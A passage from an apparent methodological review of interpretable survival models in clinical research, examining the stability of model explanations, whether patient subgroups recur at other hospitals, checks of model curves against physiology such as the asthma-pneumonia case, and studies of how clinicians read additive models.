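Schlender, Romme and colleagues (2025), in *PISA*, built readable models by searching for short formulas that combine covariates and feeding them into a Cox model or a small decision tree. Their program turns the result into a flowchart that sorts patients into groups. They built the models on 1,546 Dutch patients with breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes and tested them on 696 German patients. The formulas with a Cox model did about as well as DeepSurv. The small trees only matched an ordinary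 Cox model, though a few did as well as DeepSurv.

The best flowchart sorted patients into four groups and had a C-index of 0.688 on the German patients, higher than the neural networks' published results. This figure is probably somewhat too high, because the researchers used scores on those same patients to choose which flowcharts to highlight. On SUPPORT, the program could not match the best published models, which use more complicated mathematical operations. Schlender and colleagues attribute this to allowing only simple arithmetic.

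Short formulas are not always easy to read. The best flowchart uses two. One adds a point if the patient's progesterone receptor level is no higher than her age in years, which sets a threshold that rises with age, but few doctors would think of it that way. The other divides a sum of lymph nodes, age and hormone therapy by a sum of menopause, tumour size and lymph nodes, and the researchers concede that it is harder to interpret.

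In *A Reproducible and Extensible Framework for Benchmarking Competing Risks Survival Models*, Sierra, McLean and colleagues (2026) compared models for competing risks, where one event, such as a fatal heart attack, rules out another, such as death from cancer. They tested three regression models with readable coefficients against a forest and two neural networks, DeSurv and DeepHit, on five datasets of 418 to 50,000 patients. They tuned every adjustable model for the integrated Brier score, so that none gained from a different tuning target.

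On METABRIC, a dataset of 1,936 breast cancer patients, DeSurv did best on every overall measure. Its Brier score at five years was 0.129, against 0.133 for the Cox-type model, but the confidence intervals overlapped. On the other datasets, the best model depended on the measure. In the smallest dataset, the forest had the best integrated Brier score, while the Cox-type model and DeSurv each scored best on a different version of the C-index. One of the regressions scored best on one version of the C-index in two larger datasets, and DeepHit often came last.

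Sierra and colleagues also estimated how the differences would affect treatment. Net benefit counts the patients a model correctly selects for an intervention and subtracts a penalty for those it selects needlessly. In the Framingham heart disease data, the forest and DeSurv reached about 0.020, which is equivalent to correctly selecting 20 patients per 1,000 with no unnecessary interventions. The other models scored lower. On the 50,000 breast cancer patients, all six models had about the same net benefit. Choosing a readable model therefore reduces net benefit in only some cohorts, and a hospital would have to measure the loss on its own patients.

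### Do the curves come back after refitting?

Ketenci and colleagues show the curves of ADHAM and TimeNAM from five runs on SUPPORT, "each with identical random seeds", but don't state outright what varied between runs. Each run is probably one of the five cross-validation splits, with both models using the same seed and patients within a run. The researchers say elsewhere that they fixed the seeds so that all models would see the same splits, and they use folds and runs interchangeably in a footnote on their significance tests. If the seeds and the patients had both been the same in every run, the runs would have been nearly identical, and their agreement would not be evidence of stability.

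On this reading, the patients changed between runs. Each run trains on 56% of the cohort, or about 5,000 people. If the researchers drew the validation patients at random each time, any two runs share about half of their training patients. The curves therefore stayed similar when other patients from the same study replaced about half of the training sample. The runs are weaker evidence of stability across random seeds, because fixed seeds may have given the networks the same starting weights every time.

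In all five runs, ADHAM's heart rate and temperature curves show the best survival in the normal range. This pattern is harder to see in TimeNAM's curves. Both models show survival falling with age. The researchers judge the agreement by eye and do not measure how much the curves vary between runs. They call the results consistent but do not say that TimeNAM's curves were less so. The comparison therefore shows that the two models have different curves, but not that ADHAM's are more stable. Comparing ADHAM with a jointly trained version would be a better test of its separate training. The researchers mention that they observed instability with joint training, but they do not show the curves.

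Some stability is to be expected, since each ADHAM curve depends on a single covariate and is fitted to thousands of patients. The comparison leaves out the subgroup weights, which are harder to estimate.

### Merging subgroups without losing accuracy

Merging ADHAM's 100 subgroups into 11 to 19 barely changed its C-index on SUPPORT and raised the Brier score by at most 0.001. The merged model is easier to study because it has 11 to 19 rows of weights instead of 100.

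It does not show that the 11 subgroups exist. If every patient in a cohort had the same covariate weights, there would be no subgroups, but a model that starts with 100 groups could still learn 100 copies of the same row and scatter the patients among them. Merging those copies to 11, or to one, would leave every prediction unchanged.

Accuracy is also an insensitive measure for this purpose. Take the patient from the earlier example, whose memberships are 0.6 and 0.4 in subgroups with weights of (0.7, 0.2, 0.1) and (0.4, 0.25, 0.35) on heart rate, white cell count and age. If merging replaces both rows with their average, her hazard falls by 3%, from 0.00708 to 0.00685 a day, and her weight on age rises from 0.20 to 0.225. The merge also removes a subgroup in which age was the second most important covariate. These changes would barely affect a C-index.

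### Equally accurate models with different explanations

An explanation can also change when the modeller alters a setting that barely affects accuracy. Van Ness and Udell fitted their additive survival model with and without the step that smooths each curve. The two versions predicted about equally well, but their curves were very different, and the unsmoothed ones were too jagged. A clinician looking at either version's plots would therefore see the effect of the smoothing choice as well as patterns in the patient data, and accuracy would be no help in deciding which version to use.

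Changing the whole model gives a more encouraging result, at least at the cohort level. Sierra and colleagues ranked the nine METABRIC covariates by permutation importance for breast cancer death. All six models ranked chemotherapy first, activity of the gene MKI67 second, and activity of PGR, the progesterone receptor gene, third. They also extended SurvSHAP(t) to competing risks and found similar rankings when they averaged its values over patients and time. DeSurv and DeepHit, the best and worst models on several measures, had broadly similar patterns of contributions over time.

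The models agreed less on individual patients. The three regressions agreed almost perfectly on each patient's predicted five-year risk, but the predictions of the forest and the networks differed more, and DeepHit's differed most. Two models with similar averages but different risks for a patient must give that patient different Shapley contributions, even if they rank the covariates identically for the cohort. Sierra and colleagues did not compare the contributions patient by patient.

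*Predictive Multiplicity in Survival Models* (2025) measures such conflicts in models for machine maintenance. It collects all the models whose accuracy is within a chosen margin of the best one. A prediction counts as conflicting if it differs from the best model's by more than a set amount, such as 0.1 in survival probability. The paper then measures how common conflicts are for the model with the most conflicts and on average across cases. Hospitals could apply the same calculation to patients, for contributions as well as predictions.

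Explanations also vary with the choice of reference patients. Frank, who has diabetes but no heart failure, has a one-year survival of 0.819, while his cohort's average is 0.803 with a standard deviation of 0.084. If an analyst estimates the average from 25 randomly chosen reference patients, the estimate will exceed Frank's own figure about 18% of the time, making his contributions sum to a negative number. With 100 reference patients, this happens about 3% of the time. A local accuracy check would not reveal the problem. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) cites a 2023 study of this effect in deep learning models generally. There is little evidence for survival models, and Krzyziński and colleagues used simulated data when they recalculated explanations with 10,000 reference patients.

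*DynSHAP* (2026) tests a different kind of stability, in models that use repeated measurements. The researchers add random noise to a patient's record and measure how much the explanation changes relative to the change in the record. They keep the model fixed, so the test does not cover refitting. In simulated data and a liver disease dataset, the version with a conditional reference was less stable than the marginal one. Its median instability score, which is on a logarithmic scale, was about three times as high. The conditional version fills in hidden values with fitted regressions, which the researchers suggest add variation. A conditional reference avoids implausible patients but may make the contributions less repeatable. In a third, sparser dataset, both versions were less stable, perhaps because the model itself had overfitted.

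Researchers outside survival analysis have run resampling tests that would settle more of these questions, with mixed results. In *Unraveling immune-inflammation-aging network interactions*, a study of lasting nerve pain after shingles, average Shapley importance varied little over 100 random splits of the data, with a typical standard deviation of 2.6% of a covariate's mean importance. *Predictors of guideline-concordant treatment intensification in metastatic castration-sensitive prostate cancer* instead counts how often an automatic procedure selected each covariate. The procedure chose insurance coverage in every resample, the share of positive biopsy cores in 71%, the patient's state of residence in 46% and smoking history in 45%. The final model kept smoking and dropped state, so a reader who saw only that model would not know that the two were selected almost equally often.

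Explanations averaged over a whole cohort are the easiest to keep stable. No published study appears to have refitted a clinical survival model many times and reported how much the feature contributions for individual patients changed.

### Do patient subgroups recur in other hospitals?

The best evidence on whether patient groups recur comes from sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection, where researchers formed the groups without a survival model. The American SENECA study had sorted emergency patients with sepsis into four types using 29 routine measurements. Yoon, Sjöholm and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Validation of Clinical Sepsis Phenotypes*, repeated the procedure on 48,246 hospital visits in Stockholm, Oxford and Oslo. They then sorted each hospital's patients both by the American types and by the types found locally, and measured agreement between the two with Cohen's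 kappa, which is 0 when agreement is no better than chance and 1 when it is perfect.

Kappa was 0.32 in Stockholm, 0.37 in Oslo and 0.40 in Oxford. When the researchers sorted the Stockholm patients by the types from each of the four sources, only 41% of patients were given the same type by all four. Some of the disagreement may come from the records rather than the patients, though this makes little difference to a hospital that hoped to treat patients by type. In the American data, 21 of the 29 measurements were missing more than a fifth of their values, and the European hospitals had to replace one kind of white cell count with another.

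The types' mortality risks were reproduced better than the types themselves. The American type with the highest mortality (32%) also had the highest in Oslo (44%) and Oxford (21%). The two middle types, with mortality of 5% and 15% in the original study, had nearly the same mortality in Oslo (19% and 18%). A group can therefore keep its poor prognosis at a new hospital while containing a different mix of patients, so separate survival curves are not enough to show that a subgroup has recurred.

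Other studies report more success. *Identifying early blood glucose trajectories in sepsis linked to distinct long-term outcomes* repeated its grouping on 10,874 patients from another database and again found five patterns, such as low and stable or high and falling. Grouping by one measurement may be easier to reproduce than grouping by 29. *Prediction-guided clustering for sepsis phenotyping* is closer to ADHAM's method. It trained a neural network on several clinical prediction tasks, grouped patients by the network's internal representation of them, and identified six groups in both an Amsterdam database and an American one. Finding the same number of groups twice is a weaker test than the Stockholm comparison, which checked whether different sets of types agreed about the same patients.

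Many claims of validation rest on an even weaker procedure, in which a classifier trained on the original groups assigns new patients to them. *Unsupervised meta-clustering identifies risk clusters in acute myeloid leukemia* used this procedure to label 664 patients from other trials. Its four groups were of similar size in the new patients, and their outcomes differed in the expected directions. *Derivation and validation of generalized sepsis-induced acute respiratory failure phenotypes* did the same with four groups at a second hospital in Atlanta. But such a classifier assigns every new patient to one of the existing groups, so it would find all four groups even in a hospital where patients fell into two or seven. The results show that the labels still carry information about outcomes, but not that the new patients form the same four groups.

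Among survival models, the flowcharts of Schlender and colleagues are the closest comparison, and they also apply fixed groups to new patients. The breast cancer groups had much the same survival curves in Germany as in the Netherlands. For cancer that had spread to the spine, the researchers built flowcharts on 1,043 patients and tested them on 339 from a national trial. In one flowchart, survival in the group with the worst prognosis overlapped with survival in the other groups in the trial. The trial had excluded patients with neurological symptoms and included few patients from the worst group.

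Groups of patients with similar risk should separate wherever the model ranks patients well. ADHAM's subgroups rest on a stronger claim, that different covariates drive risk in different groups of patients. Nobody appears to have tested this claim by retraining such a model at a second hospital and checking whether the same groups emerge. The three datasets in the ADHAM study cannot be used for this test because they cover different illnesses and record different covariates.

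## Checks against known physiology

An explanation that stays the same when the model is refitted can still be wrong, because the model may repeat the same mistake on every sample. Many papers therefore compare their explanations with what doctors know. If a model's temperature curve shows the best survival near 37 °C, readers may trust its other curves too, including those whose correct shape is unknown. That trust is justified only if a bad explanation would have failed the same comparison.

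### What ADHAM showed on SUPPORT

Ketenci and colleagues compare their results with known physiology at all three levels. At the population level, they discuss temperature, heart rate and age. Survival is best at temperatures of 36 to 37.5 °C and at 60 to 100 heartbeats a minute, and it falls with age.

At the subgroup level, the researchers describe four of the merged groups. One has slow heart and breathing rates, with heavy weights on both. Another has few white blood cells, a fast heart rate and fast breathing. High temperature dominates a third, and age and cancer stand out in a fourth. The researchers conclude that heavy weights consistently fall on covariates outside their normal ranges. But the colours in their heat map show distance from the average of a seriously ill cohort. If that cohort's heart rate averaged 95, a subgroup averaging 75 would look low, although 75 is normal. The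 map also prints the averages, so readers can check them against normal ranges.

At the patient level, they split the hazards of four people:

| Patient | Recorded values | Largest parts of the predicted hazard |
|---|---|---|
| First | Low heart rate, breathing rate and blood pressure | The same three, immediately |
| 4156 | High white cell count, advanced cancer | White cell count early, cancer later |
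| 3182 | Older, with moderately abnormal measurements | Age |
| 377 | Low blood pressure, high white cell count | The same two |

These explanations make medical sense. Ketenci and colleagues suggest that patient 4156's white cell count points to an infection, which would explain why the count matters early and the cancer later. They do not report whether this patient had an infection, or how they chose these four people from 8,873. The check therefore compares the model's contributions with its inputs, not with a diagnosis or a cause of death.

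Almost any explanation of patient 3182's hazard would have passed the check against known physiology. The patient is old and has several moderately abnormal measurements, so attributing most of the hazard to blood pressure or breathing rate would have looked as reasonable as attributing most of it to age.

### The temperature curve and the intensive-care study

For the normal ranges, the ADHAM paper cites *Association of body temperature and mortality in critically ill patients* (Tan, Chen and colleagues, 2024). The study used each patient's median temperature over the first 48 hours, drawn from two American intensive-care databases, MIMIC-IV (43,537 admissions) and eICU (75,184). Its additive models adjusted for age, sex, other illnesses, two severity scores, the size of temperature swings, and treatment with ventilation, dialysis, steroids or drugs that raise blood pressure.

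The risk of dying in hospital followed a U-shaped curve against body temperature and was lowest at 36.8 °C in one database and 37.0 °C in the other. For every additional 10% of the 48 hours that a patient spent below 36 °C, the odds of death were 8% higher in MIMIC-IV and 18% higher in eICU. For every additional 10% spent above 38 °C, the odds were 9% higher in both.

ADHAM's curve has the same general shape, which counts in its favour, but the match is looser than the citation suggests. Tan and colleagues propose a normal range of 36 to 38 °C, not 36 to 37.5 °C, and they did not study heart rate as a risk factor. The heart rate range of 60 to 100 beats per minute is a textbook convention for healthy adults.

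Another difference is that Tan and colleagues estimate how risk varies with temperature among otherwise similar patients, whereas each ADHAM curve is unadjusted. Their analysis is closer to TimeNAM, whose jointly fitted curves showed the normal range less clearly. The U shape remained after adjustment in more than 118,000 intensive-care patients, so TimeNAM may have missed something. But SUPPORT is smaller and has different patients, so the adjusted effect of temperature could instead be flatter there.

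The U shape does not appear in every group of patients. In *The Nonlinear Relationship Between Temperature and Prognosis in Sepsis-induced Coagulopathy Patients*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) analysed 9,860 people whose sepsis had disturbed their blood clotting. Compared with patients whose highest temperature on the first day was 36 to 37 °C, the hazard ratio for death within 28 days was 0.76 for those at 38 to 39 °C, 0.72 for those at 39 °C or more, and 2.60 for those below 36 °C. In this group, fever was associated with better survival. These patients come from MIMIC-IV, one of the two databases behind the U shape. One could therefore also have cited a study to support an ADHAM curve that rose at low temperatures and stayed flat at high ones.

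Treatment also complicates the benchmark. *Low body temperature and mortality in critically ill patients*, a study of people with coronary heart disease, found higher mortality at low temperatures. According to the paper, doctors may have deliberately cooled some patients, which could make low temperatures look less dangerous than they are and hide harm caused by high ones.

### Known markers in liver disease and cancer

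Nguyen and Guilloux also compared DynSurvX's results with medical knowledge. In their dataset of patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease, serum bilirubin contributed most to Dynamic-DeepHit's predictions, followed by albumin and prothrombin time, a measure of how fast blood clots. The researchers call this consistent with established clinical knowledge, citing a 1994 paper that they also cite as a source of the dataset. The model's results and the knowledge they are checked against therefore come partly from the same patients.

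The test was also easy to pass. The Mayo risk score, a long-established formula for this disease, uses bilirubin, albumin, prothrombin time, age and swelling from fluid, which are five of the seven covariates the models received. Three covariates drawn at random from the seven would all be in the score 29% of the time. CoxSig predicted much worse on these data, yet it relied mainly on age, which is also in the score.

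The breast cancer results were harder to check against medical knowledge. Nguyen and Guilloux used two tumour markers measured repeatedly in the blood, CEA and CA15-3, and five fixed covariates such as stage and smoking history. CoxSig and Dynamic-DeepHit ranked the two markers highest, in line with their known prognostic value. DySurv relied more on CEA, gave CA15-3 a smaller part, and spread the rest over the fixed covariates. CoxSig gave more weight to early and recent measurements, Dynamic-DeepHit to recent ones, and DySurv to neither. All three models had similar, moderate accuracy. Medical knowledge supports the general importance of both markers, but it cannot settle which model has the right timing, the information DynSurvX adds, and the researchers urge caution here.

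In their paper on gradients, Langbein and colleagues explained a network that predicts survival with glioma, a type of brain tumour, from microscope images and four other covariates. They trained it on 1,239 samples and tested it on 266, with a C-index of 0.713. They used the example of a 43-year-old man whose tumour had a mutation in an IDH gene, which doctors associate with a better prognosis. The tumour did not have the 1p/19q codeletion, the joint loss of parts of two chromosomes. Tumours without this codeletion tend to be more invasive and to resist treatment. GradSHAP(t) gave the mutation a positive contribution at all times. The man's predicted survival started above the average and later fell below it. The researchers tentatively attribute this change to the missing codeletion and a fading effect of the mutation.

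The sign of the mutation's effect matches the medical classification of gliomas. But the researchers chose the four covariates because of earlier results, so it is not surprising that the model used them in the expected direction. The timing is harder to check because constant effects can produce the same pattern on the survival scale, as they did for Frank.

The eye cancer example in Langbein and colleagues' paper on interactions shows the same limit. Their boosted trees used nine covariates, had a C-index of 0.758 on 77 validation patients, and relied most on age, tumour diameter and the rate of cell division. Small, slowly dividing tumours were already expected to predict longer survival. The new finding was a negative interaction between tumour diameter and the rate of cell division, which the researchers do not compare with outside medical evidence. For a breast cancer patient in the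 same paper, cancer-free lymph nodes and breast-conserving surgery interacted strongly, which the researchers interpret as a sign of a good prognosis. Surgeons choose that operation for early tumours, so the surgery covariate partly reflects their judgement of the patient.

### Plausible stories for opposite results

Mastroleo and colleagues reduced two SurvKAN models of breast cancer to short formulas and explained each term medically. In the first dataset, which tracks recurrence, the hazard falls with age, and they suggest this is because younger patients have more aggressive tumours. In METABRIC, which tracks overall survival, the hazard rises in middle age and then levels off, which they attribute to competing risks, since older patients increasingly die of other illnesses. Both explanations may be right, because the outcomes differ. But it would not have been hard to explain the formulas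 medically if they had been the other way round.

The METABRIC formula also contains a term of +0.26 for chemotherapy, so patients who had chemotherapy have about 1.3 times the hazard of those who did not. The positive sign was unexpected, and the researchers looked for a cause. The likely cause, as they explain, is that doctors give chemotherapy to patients with more severe disease, and they warn against reading the term as a causal effect.

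The researchers looked less closely at results that seemed right. The recurrence formula adds 0.38 to the log-hazard for a grade II tumour and 0.30 for grade III. As written, it gives grade III tumours, which look the most abnormal under the microscope, a lower risk than grade II. The researchers list tumour grade among the factors that the model "correctly identified" as raising risk. Both terms are positive, so checking only their signs would miss that the two grades are in the wrong order.

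### When asthma looked protective

*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the best-known case of an explanation that contradicted medical knowledge. In the mid-1990s, a large American project tested whether machine learning could predict who would die of pneumonia, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat low-risk patients at home. Neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. The AUC is a ranking measure like the C-index, but for yes-or-no outcomes.

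Another method in the project produced readable rules, one of which linked asthma to a lower risk of dying among pneumonia patients. This was true in the data because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died at a lower rate than pneumonia patients in general. Without that treatment, their risk would have been much higher.

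Suppose 5% of asthma patients die with intensive care and 25% would die at home. A model trained on past patients who received intensive care accurately predicts a 5% risk for them. If the hospital sends home everyone with a predicted risk below 6%, asthma patients lose that care, and 250 of every 1,000 die instead of 50.

The project could have repaired the networks, for example by dropping asthma from the inputs, but it rejected them because nobody could see what else they had learned. Caruana and colleagues give the hypothetical example of pregnant women, who might also receive aggressive care and so appear to be at low risk. The project went ahead only with readable models such as logistic regression. Logistic regression had learned the same thing about asthma, but the researchers could correct it by changing the sign of one weight.

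Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues trained an additive model with ten pair terms on 14,199 pneumonia patients from the project, 10.86% of whom had died. It predicts death as a yes-or-no outcome, without censoring, but its curves work like those of an additive survival model. Its AUC of 0.857 was the best of the models they compared, and it again showed asthma as protective. Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk. The researchers suspect that these patients too received earlier or more aggressive care, and they would investigate before removing or redrawing the curves.

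Accuracy scores would not have revealed the problem, because the test patients had received the same care as the training patients. The asthma term probably improved predictions for them, so removing it would make the model's scores slightly worse.

If a modeller drops asthma and retrains, the model can attribute part of its effect to related covariates such as wheezing and chronic lung disease. Setting the asthma term to zero after training avoids this, but the model may already attribute some of the effect to those covariates. In ADHAM, deleting a curve would lower every patient's hazard because every contribution is positive, so the modeller would have to redraw the curve or move its weight to others.

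### Steps at treatment thresholds

Treatment can also affect the shape of a single curve. In *The hidden risk of round numbers and sharp thresholds in clinical practice*, Lengerich, Caruana and colleagues (2025) used readable additive models to look for sudden changes in mortality and found steps in risk near round numbers that doctors use as treatment cut-offs.

Suppose that the risk of death without treatment rises smoothly with creatinine, a blood marker of kidney function, from 10% at 1.9 to 11% at 2.1. Doctors treat everyone at 2.0 or above, and the treatment halves the risk. The recorded risk then falls from 10% at 1.9 to 5.5% at 2.1. This drop is correct for these patients, although a physician checking the curve against physiology would call it an error because worse kidney function should not lower risk. The drop also raises the question of whether people just below the cut-off would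 benefit from treatment. Smoothing could hide the drop, which would make the curve look more like a textbook's but give less warning that treatment is affecting the recorded risk.

The SUPPORT covariates include no treatments, so they don't show whether a patient with a mean blood pressure of 80 is on drugs that keep it there. ADHAM's blood pressure curve averages patients who are on such drugs with those who aren't, and its temperature curve includes the effect of any treatment for fever. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, could adjust for several treatments.

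### How much agreement is worth

Ketenci and colleagues judged agreement by eye after training and commented on three covariates. SUPPORT has others with well-known normal ranges, such as sodium, creatinine and white cell count. The procedure did not require the researchers to count a puzzling curve for any of these as a failure.

The larger problem is that ADHAM's curves would probably have matched known physiology even if the rest of the model were useless. Each curve is fitted to one covariate and the outcomes, so a Kaplan–Meier curve for each of several temperature bands would show much the same pattern. The agreement therefore confirms that the networks fit the data and that very ill people with abnormal vital signs tend to die sooner, but it is weak evidence that the weights or the patient-level contributions are right.

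Suppose a sound explanation would show the familiar temperature curve 95% of the time and a faulty one 90% of the time. A reader who thought the two equally likely beforehand should, after seeing the curve, be 51% confident that the explanation is sound.

A model can also show a familiar pattern when the usual explanation for it is wrong. Suppose temperature has no effect on survival, but infection triples the hazard, and 60% of patients with fever have an infection, compared with 20% of those without. On average, patients with fever then have 2.2 times the hazard of an uninfected patient, and patients without fever have 1.4 times. The unadjusted curve shows fever raising the hazard by 57%, and a doctor would accept it, although fever itself does no harm.

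The subgroup weights pass their check for a similar reason. Abnormal values usually lie on the high parts of the curves, and for patients who die early, training improves the fit by shifting weight to the curves with the highest hazards. Weight therefore tends to follow abnormal values even if the subgroups do not match real types of patient.

A check of direction also misses treatment effects that hide only part of a risk. If intensive care had lowered asthma patients' risk to 12%, against 10% for everyone else, the model would have shown asthma as harmful. Doctors would have approved of the curve, even though it gave these patients about half the 25% risk they would face at home.

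### What can cause a mismatch

When a curve looks wrong, the model may be at fault, but there are several other possibilities:

| Cause | Example | How to investigate |
|---|---|---|
| Treatment | Asthma lowers the predicted risk of death from pneumonia | Ask what care these patients received |
| Severity or another confounder | Chemotherapy raises the predicted risk in METABRIC | Compare patients with similar disease |
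| Concurvity | Good eye opening raises risk in coma model C | Refit and see whether the curves trade places |
| Codes for missing values | Most patients in the pneumonia data have a heart rate of 0 | Plot how many patients have each value |

The last cause can matter a great deal, as it did in the pneumonia data. Caruana and colleagues found a recorded heart rate of 0 for 91% of patients, which meant that staff had not measured it or had assumed it was normal. The model's risk curve was high at 10 to 30 beats per minute and at 125 to 200. It was flat from 40 to 120, but no patient had a recorded rate in that range, so the flat stretch contained no information. Similarly, risk was lower for patients with a blood urea nitrogen (a kidney test) of 0, probably because doctors had not ordered the test for people who looked well.

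Filled-in values can also produce false agreement with known physiology. Suppose white cell count has no relation to survival, and 20% of the patients who have the test die. Doctors skip the test for healthier patients, of whom 10% die, and the hospital's software enters a normal count of 9 for them. If half the patients recorded at 9 are untested, the risk at that value is 15%, against 20% everywhere else. The risk curve then dips at the normal value, as clinicians would expect, but the dip comes entirely from the missing tests.

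Filled-in missing values are unlikely to explain ADHAM's curves on SUPPORT. Ketenci and colleagues do not describe how they handled missing values there, but their patient count matches the common version of the dataset, which drops everyone with missing values. Only 2.5% of patients had any, too few to bend the curves much. The matching count does not rule out that someone filled in values before releasing the data, so a reader of the subgroup with slow heart and breathing rates should first look for zeros among its measurements. The risk is greater where researchers fill the gaps themselves, as Ketenci did in the thesis.

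### What a stronger check would need

Ketenci and colleagues report no predictions fixed in advance, negative controls or blinded raters. All three would be feasible on SUPPORT.

Before anyone trains the model, clinicians could write down the expected direction of every covariate's effect and, where the risk should be U-shaped, the range where its lowest point should lie. The researchers would then report every hit and miss. If a temperature curve's lowest point were equally likely to fall anywhere between 34 and 40 °C, it would land between 36 and 38 °C by luck a third of the time. Five independent curves with the same odds would all succeed by luck about one time in 243. The predictions should also cover adjusted effects, which a table of survival by temperature band cannot show.

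**Negative controls.** A negative control tests a method where it should find no effect. Researchers could add a copy of the temperature column with its values shuffled among patients. The copy's population curve should be flat, and its share of any patient's hazard should be close to zero. ADHAM might well give it a larger share. The copy's curve would sit near the cohort's average hazard, and the training reward for even weights would favour giving it some weight, so a meaningless covariate could appear in every patient's explanation. For the subgroups, researchers could shuffle the rows of weights among the groups and count how often heavy weights still fall on unusual measurements. This should happen clearly more often with the true pairing than with the shuffled ones.

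In a blinded check, clinicians could see four curves for each covariate, one from the model and three decoys, without being told which is which. They would pick the curve that best fits their knowledge. The decoys could, for example, come from models trained on shuffled outcomes or be mirror images of the real curve. With eight covariates, a rater who guessed would be right twice on average, and at least six times only 0.4% of the time. The decoys matter because a doctor who sees a single curve labelled "temperature" can usually find a reason for its shape.

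These checks would not reveal a treatment that hides part of a risk without reversing it. To detect one, the clinicians' list would also have to name the findings that trigger routine treatment and the direction in which that treatment should bend the curve. In the pneumonia project, anyone who knew that the hospitals sent asthma patients straight to intensive care could have put asthma on that list before the first model was trained.

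## Studies with clinicians

Checking a model's curves against medical knowledge works only if doctors can read the curves. In *An Evaluation of the Doctor-Interpretability of Generalized Additive Models with Interactions*, Hegselmann, Volkert and colleagues (2020) tested this with twelve doctors in the intensive care and anaesthesia department of a German university hospital. Their additive model used MIMIC-III data to predict death in hospital from 17 measurements over the first 48 hours. Like the pneumonia model, it had a yes-or-no outcome, without event times or censoring.

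After a ten-minute video, each doctor worked through eight plots, four of single covariates and four of pairs. Half agreed with medical knowledge and half contradicted it. The doctors read off values, judged yes-or-no statements and decided whether to keep each plot in the model. One statement was that 35 breaths a minute carries a lower risk than 30. The last row of the table is Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

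| | All twelve | Scientific background | Specialists | Residents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Values read correctly | 91% | 89% | 100% | 84% |
| Statements judged correctly | 83% | 82% | 89% | 78% |
| Agreement on which plots to keep | 0.01 | 0.21 | −0.06 | −0.12 |

Guessing would get half of the statements right, so if the doctors guessed whenever they did not know the answer, they knew it for about two thirds of the statements. Their median confidence was still "Certain". The specialists scored best but were less confident than the doctors with a scientific background. The researchers warn that doctors may overestimate how well they understand such plots.

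The doctors read implausible plots about as accurately as plausible ones, so they probably disagreed more about what to do with a plot than about what it showed. Hegselmann and colleagues had expected this. Some doctors kept implausible curves and would have treated the model's output with caution, while others kept only curves that matched their knowledge. Two hospitals could therefore review the same model and approve different versions of it.

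The questions did not test whether the doctors knew how large an effect was, so a doctor could have answered all of them without noticing a possible error in the units. The questionnaire gave risk in "log10-odds", but the paper converts the model's base risk of −2.48 to 7.71%, which is correct only for natural logarithms. If the label was wrong, a curve height of −0.154 meant 14% lower odds of death, not the 30% that the label implied.

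While preparing the questionnaire, the researchers also found concurvity in the model. It had one curve for the total coma score and others for the score's components, so readers had to interpret them together. Suppose a patient's eye score falls from 4 to 3 and the total from 15 to 14. If this lowers the eye curve's contribution by 0.1 and raises the total curve's by 0.3, the log-odds of death rise by 0.2. A doctor reviewing only the eye curve would see that worse eye opening lowered the risk and might delete the curve. The model would then overstate the increase as 0.3.

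### Letting physicians delete curves

In *Development and validation of an interpretable 3 day intensive care unit readmission prediction model*, Hegselmann, Ertmer and colleagues (2022) had physicians review and edit an additive model. It predicted whether patients leaving intensive care would return or die within three days, as a yes-or-no outcome. Two senior physicians and the model's developer inspected 85 plots in four hours, about three minutes each. They flagged problems in 33 and removed 18.

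During the inspection, the physicians found that five curves for partial thromboplastin time, a measure of blood clotting, reflected a measurement procedure that the hospital had since changed. They recognised this from plots of how the values were distributed and removed all five curves.

The team reported a tendency to make up explanations for curves without clear evidence, and to trust that the algorithm had found something useful when a curve was hard to interpret. Unclear curves may therefore get less scrutiny than clear ones.

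Hegselmann and colleagues conclude that the inspection improved performance on held-out patients, but in their figures the whole gain comes from dropping the five pair plots. The model with all 85 plots had an AUC of 0.646. A version with only the 80 single curves scored 0.681, and the final model, which also left out 13 single curves that the team had rejected, scored 0.680. An automatic comparison would also have led to dropping the pair plots. On a measure that gives more weight to finding the rare readmissions, removing the 13 curves lowered the score from 0.130 to 0.119, which is within the variation between data splits. The physicians' choices reduced accuracy little, but their benefit would show only in future patients, for example those whose clotting time the hospital measured in the new way.

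### Showing clinicians risk over time

In *Visualizing and Interpreting Temporal Care Team Dynamics for Cancer Survival Risk Analysis*, Huang, Lu and Ma (2026) built a tool that charts the predicted weekly risk of death for each of 505 people with breast, lung or colorectal cancer. Beside the risk, it shows the contributions of care-team characteristics, such as which specialties had opened the patient's notes. They demonstrated the tool in two online sessions with 13 and 11 participants, who included physicians, health researchers and members of the team that had built it.

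One clinician asked whether the two patients in the demonstration had the same cancer stage and had waited equally long for their first treatment. If they differed, the difference in risk might reflect their disease rather than their care. For the second session, the researchers chose two patients at the same stage. Experts also asked to see the patients' other illnesses, and warned that more contact with surgeons or hospital doctors could be a sign of complications.

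The researchers trained the tool's model on whether each patient was recorded as dead, using the same label for every week. A displayed risk of 46% in week 9 is therefore an estimate of how likely the patient is to belong to the deceased group, given the record so far. It is easy to mistake for a hazard, which would be the chance of dying in that week. The cohort excluded patients who died too early to fill a 15-month window ending a year after diagnosis, so hardly anyone in it could have died during the weeks on the chart. This made the hazard in those weeks close to zero, even for a patient whose displayed risk averaged 86.5%. The feedback that Huang and colleagues report does not mention the difference between this risk and a hazard.

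In *Clinical usability of an explainable AI decision support tool*, a 2026 study of lung cancer, twenty oncologists, half of them lung specialists, each assessed ten patients from clinical data and images. They then reassessed the same patients with the model's output and Shapley explanations for the whole model and for each patient. Because the predictions and explanations were shown together, the study cannot separate their effects. Doctors might also have changed their judgements on a second look without the model.

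Neither study tested how clinicians read a survival explanation. *Explainable Survival Modeling in Pediatric Hematopoietic Stem Cell Transplantation* does explain a time-to-event model, using SurvSHAP(t) and breakdown plots. A breakdown plot reveals the covariates in a single order. According to the paper, many clinicians find these plots readable, but readers may not notice that the order matters, as it did for Frank, the patient with diabetes but no heart failure.

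No published experiment appears to have measured how accurately clinicians interpret hazards, survival curves or contributions that change over time. In a simple test, researchers could show some doctors Frank's SurvSHAP(t) chart and others his constant hazard, ask both groups whether his condition is getting worse, and compare the error rates.

### Which level do clinicians ask for?

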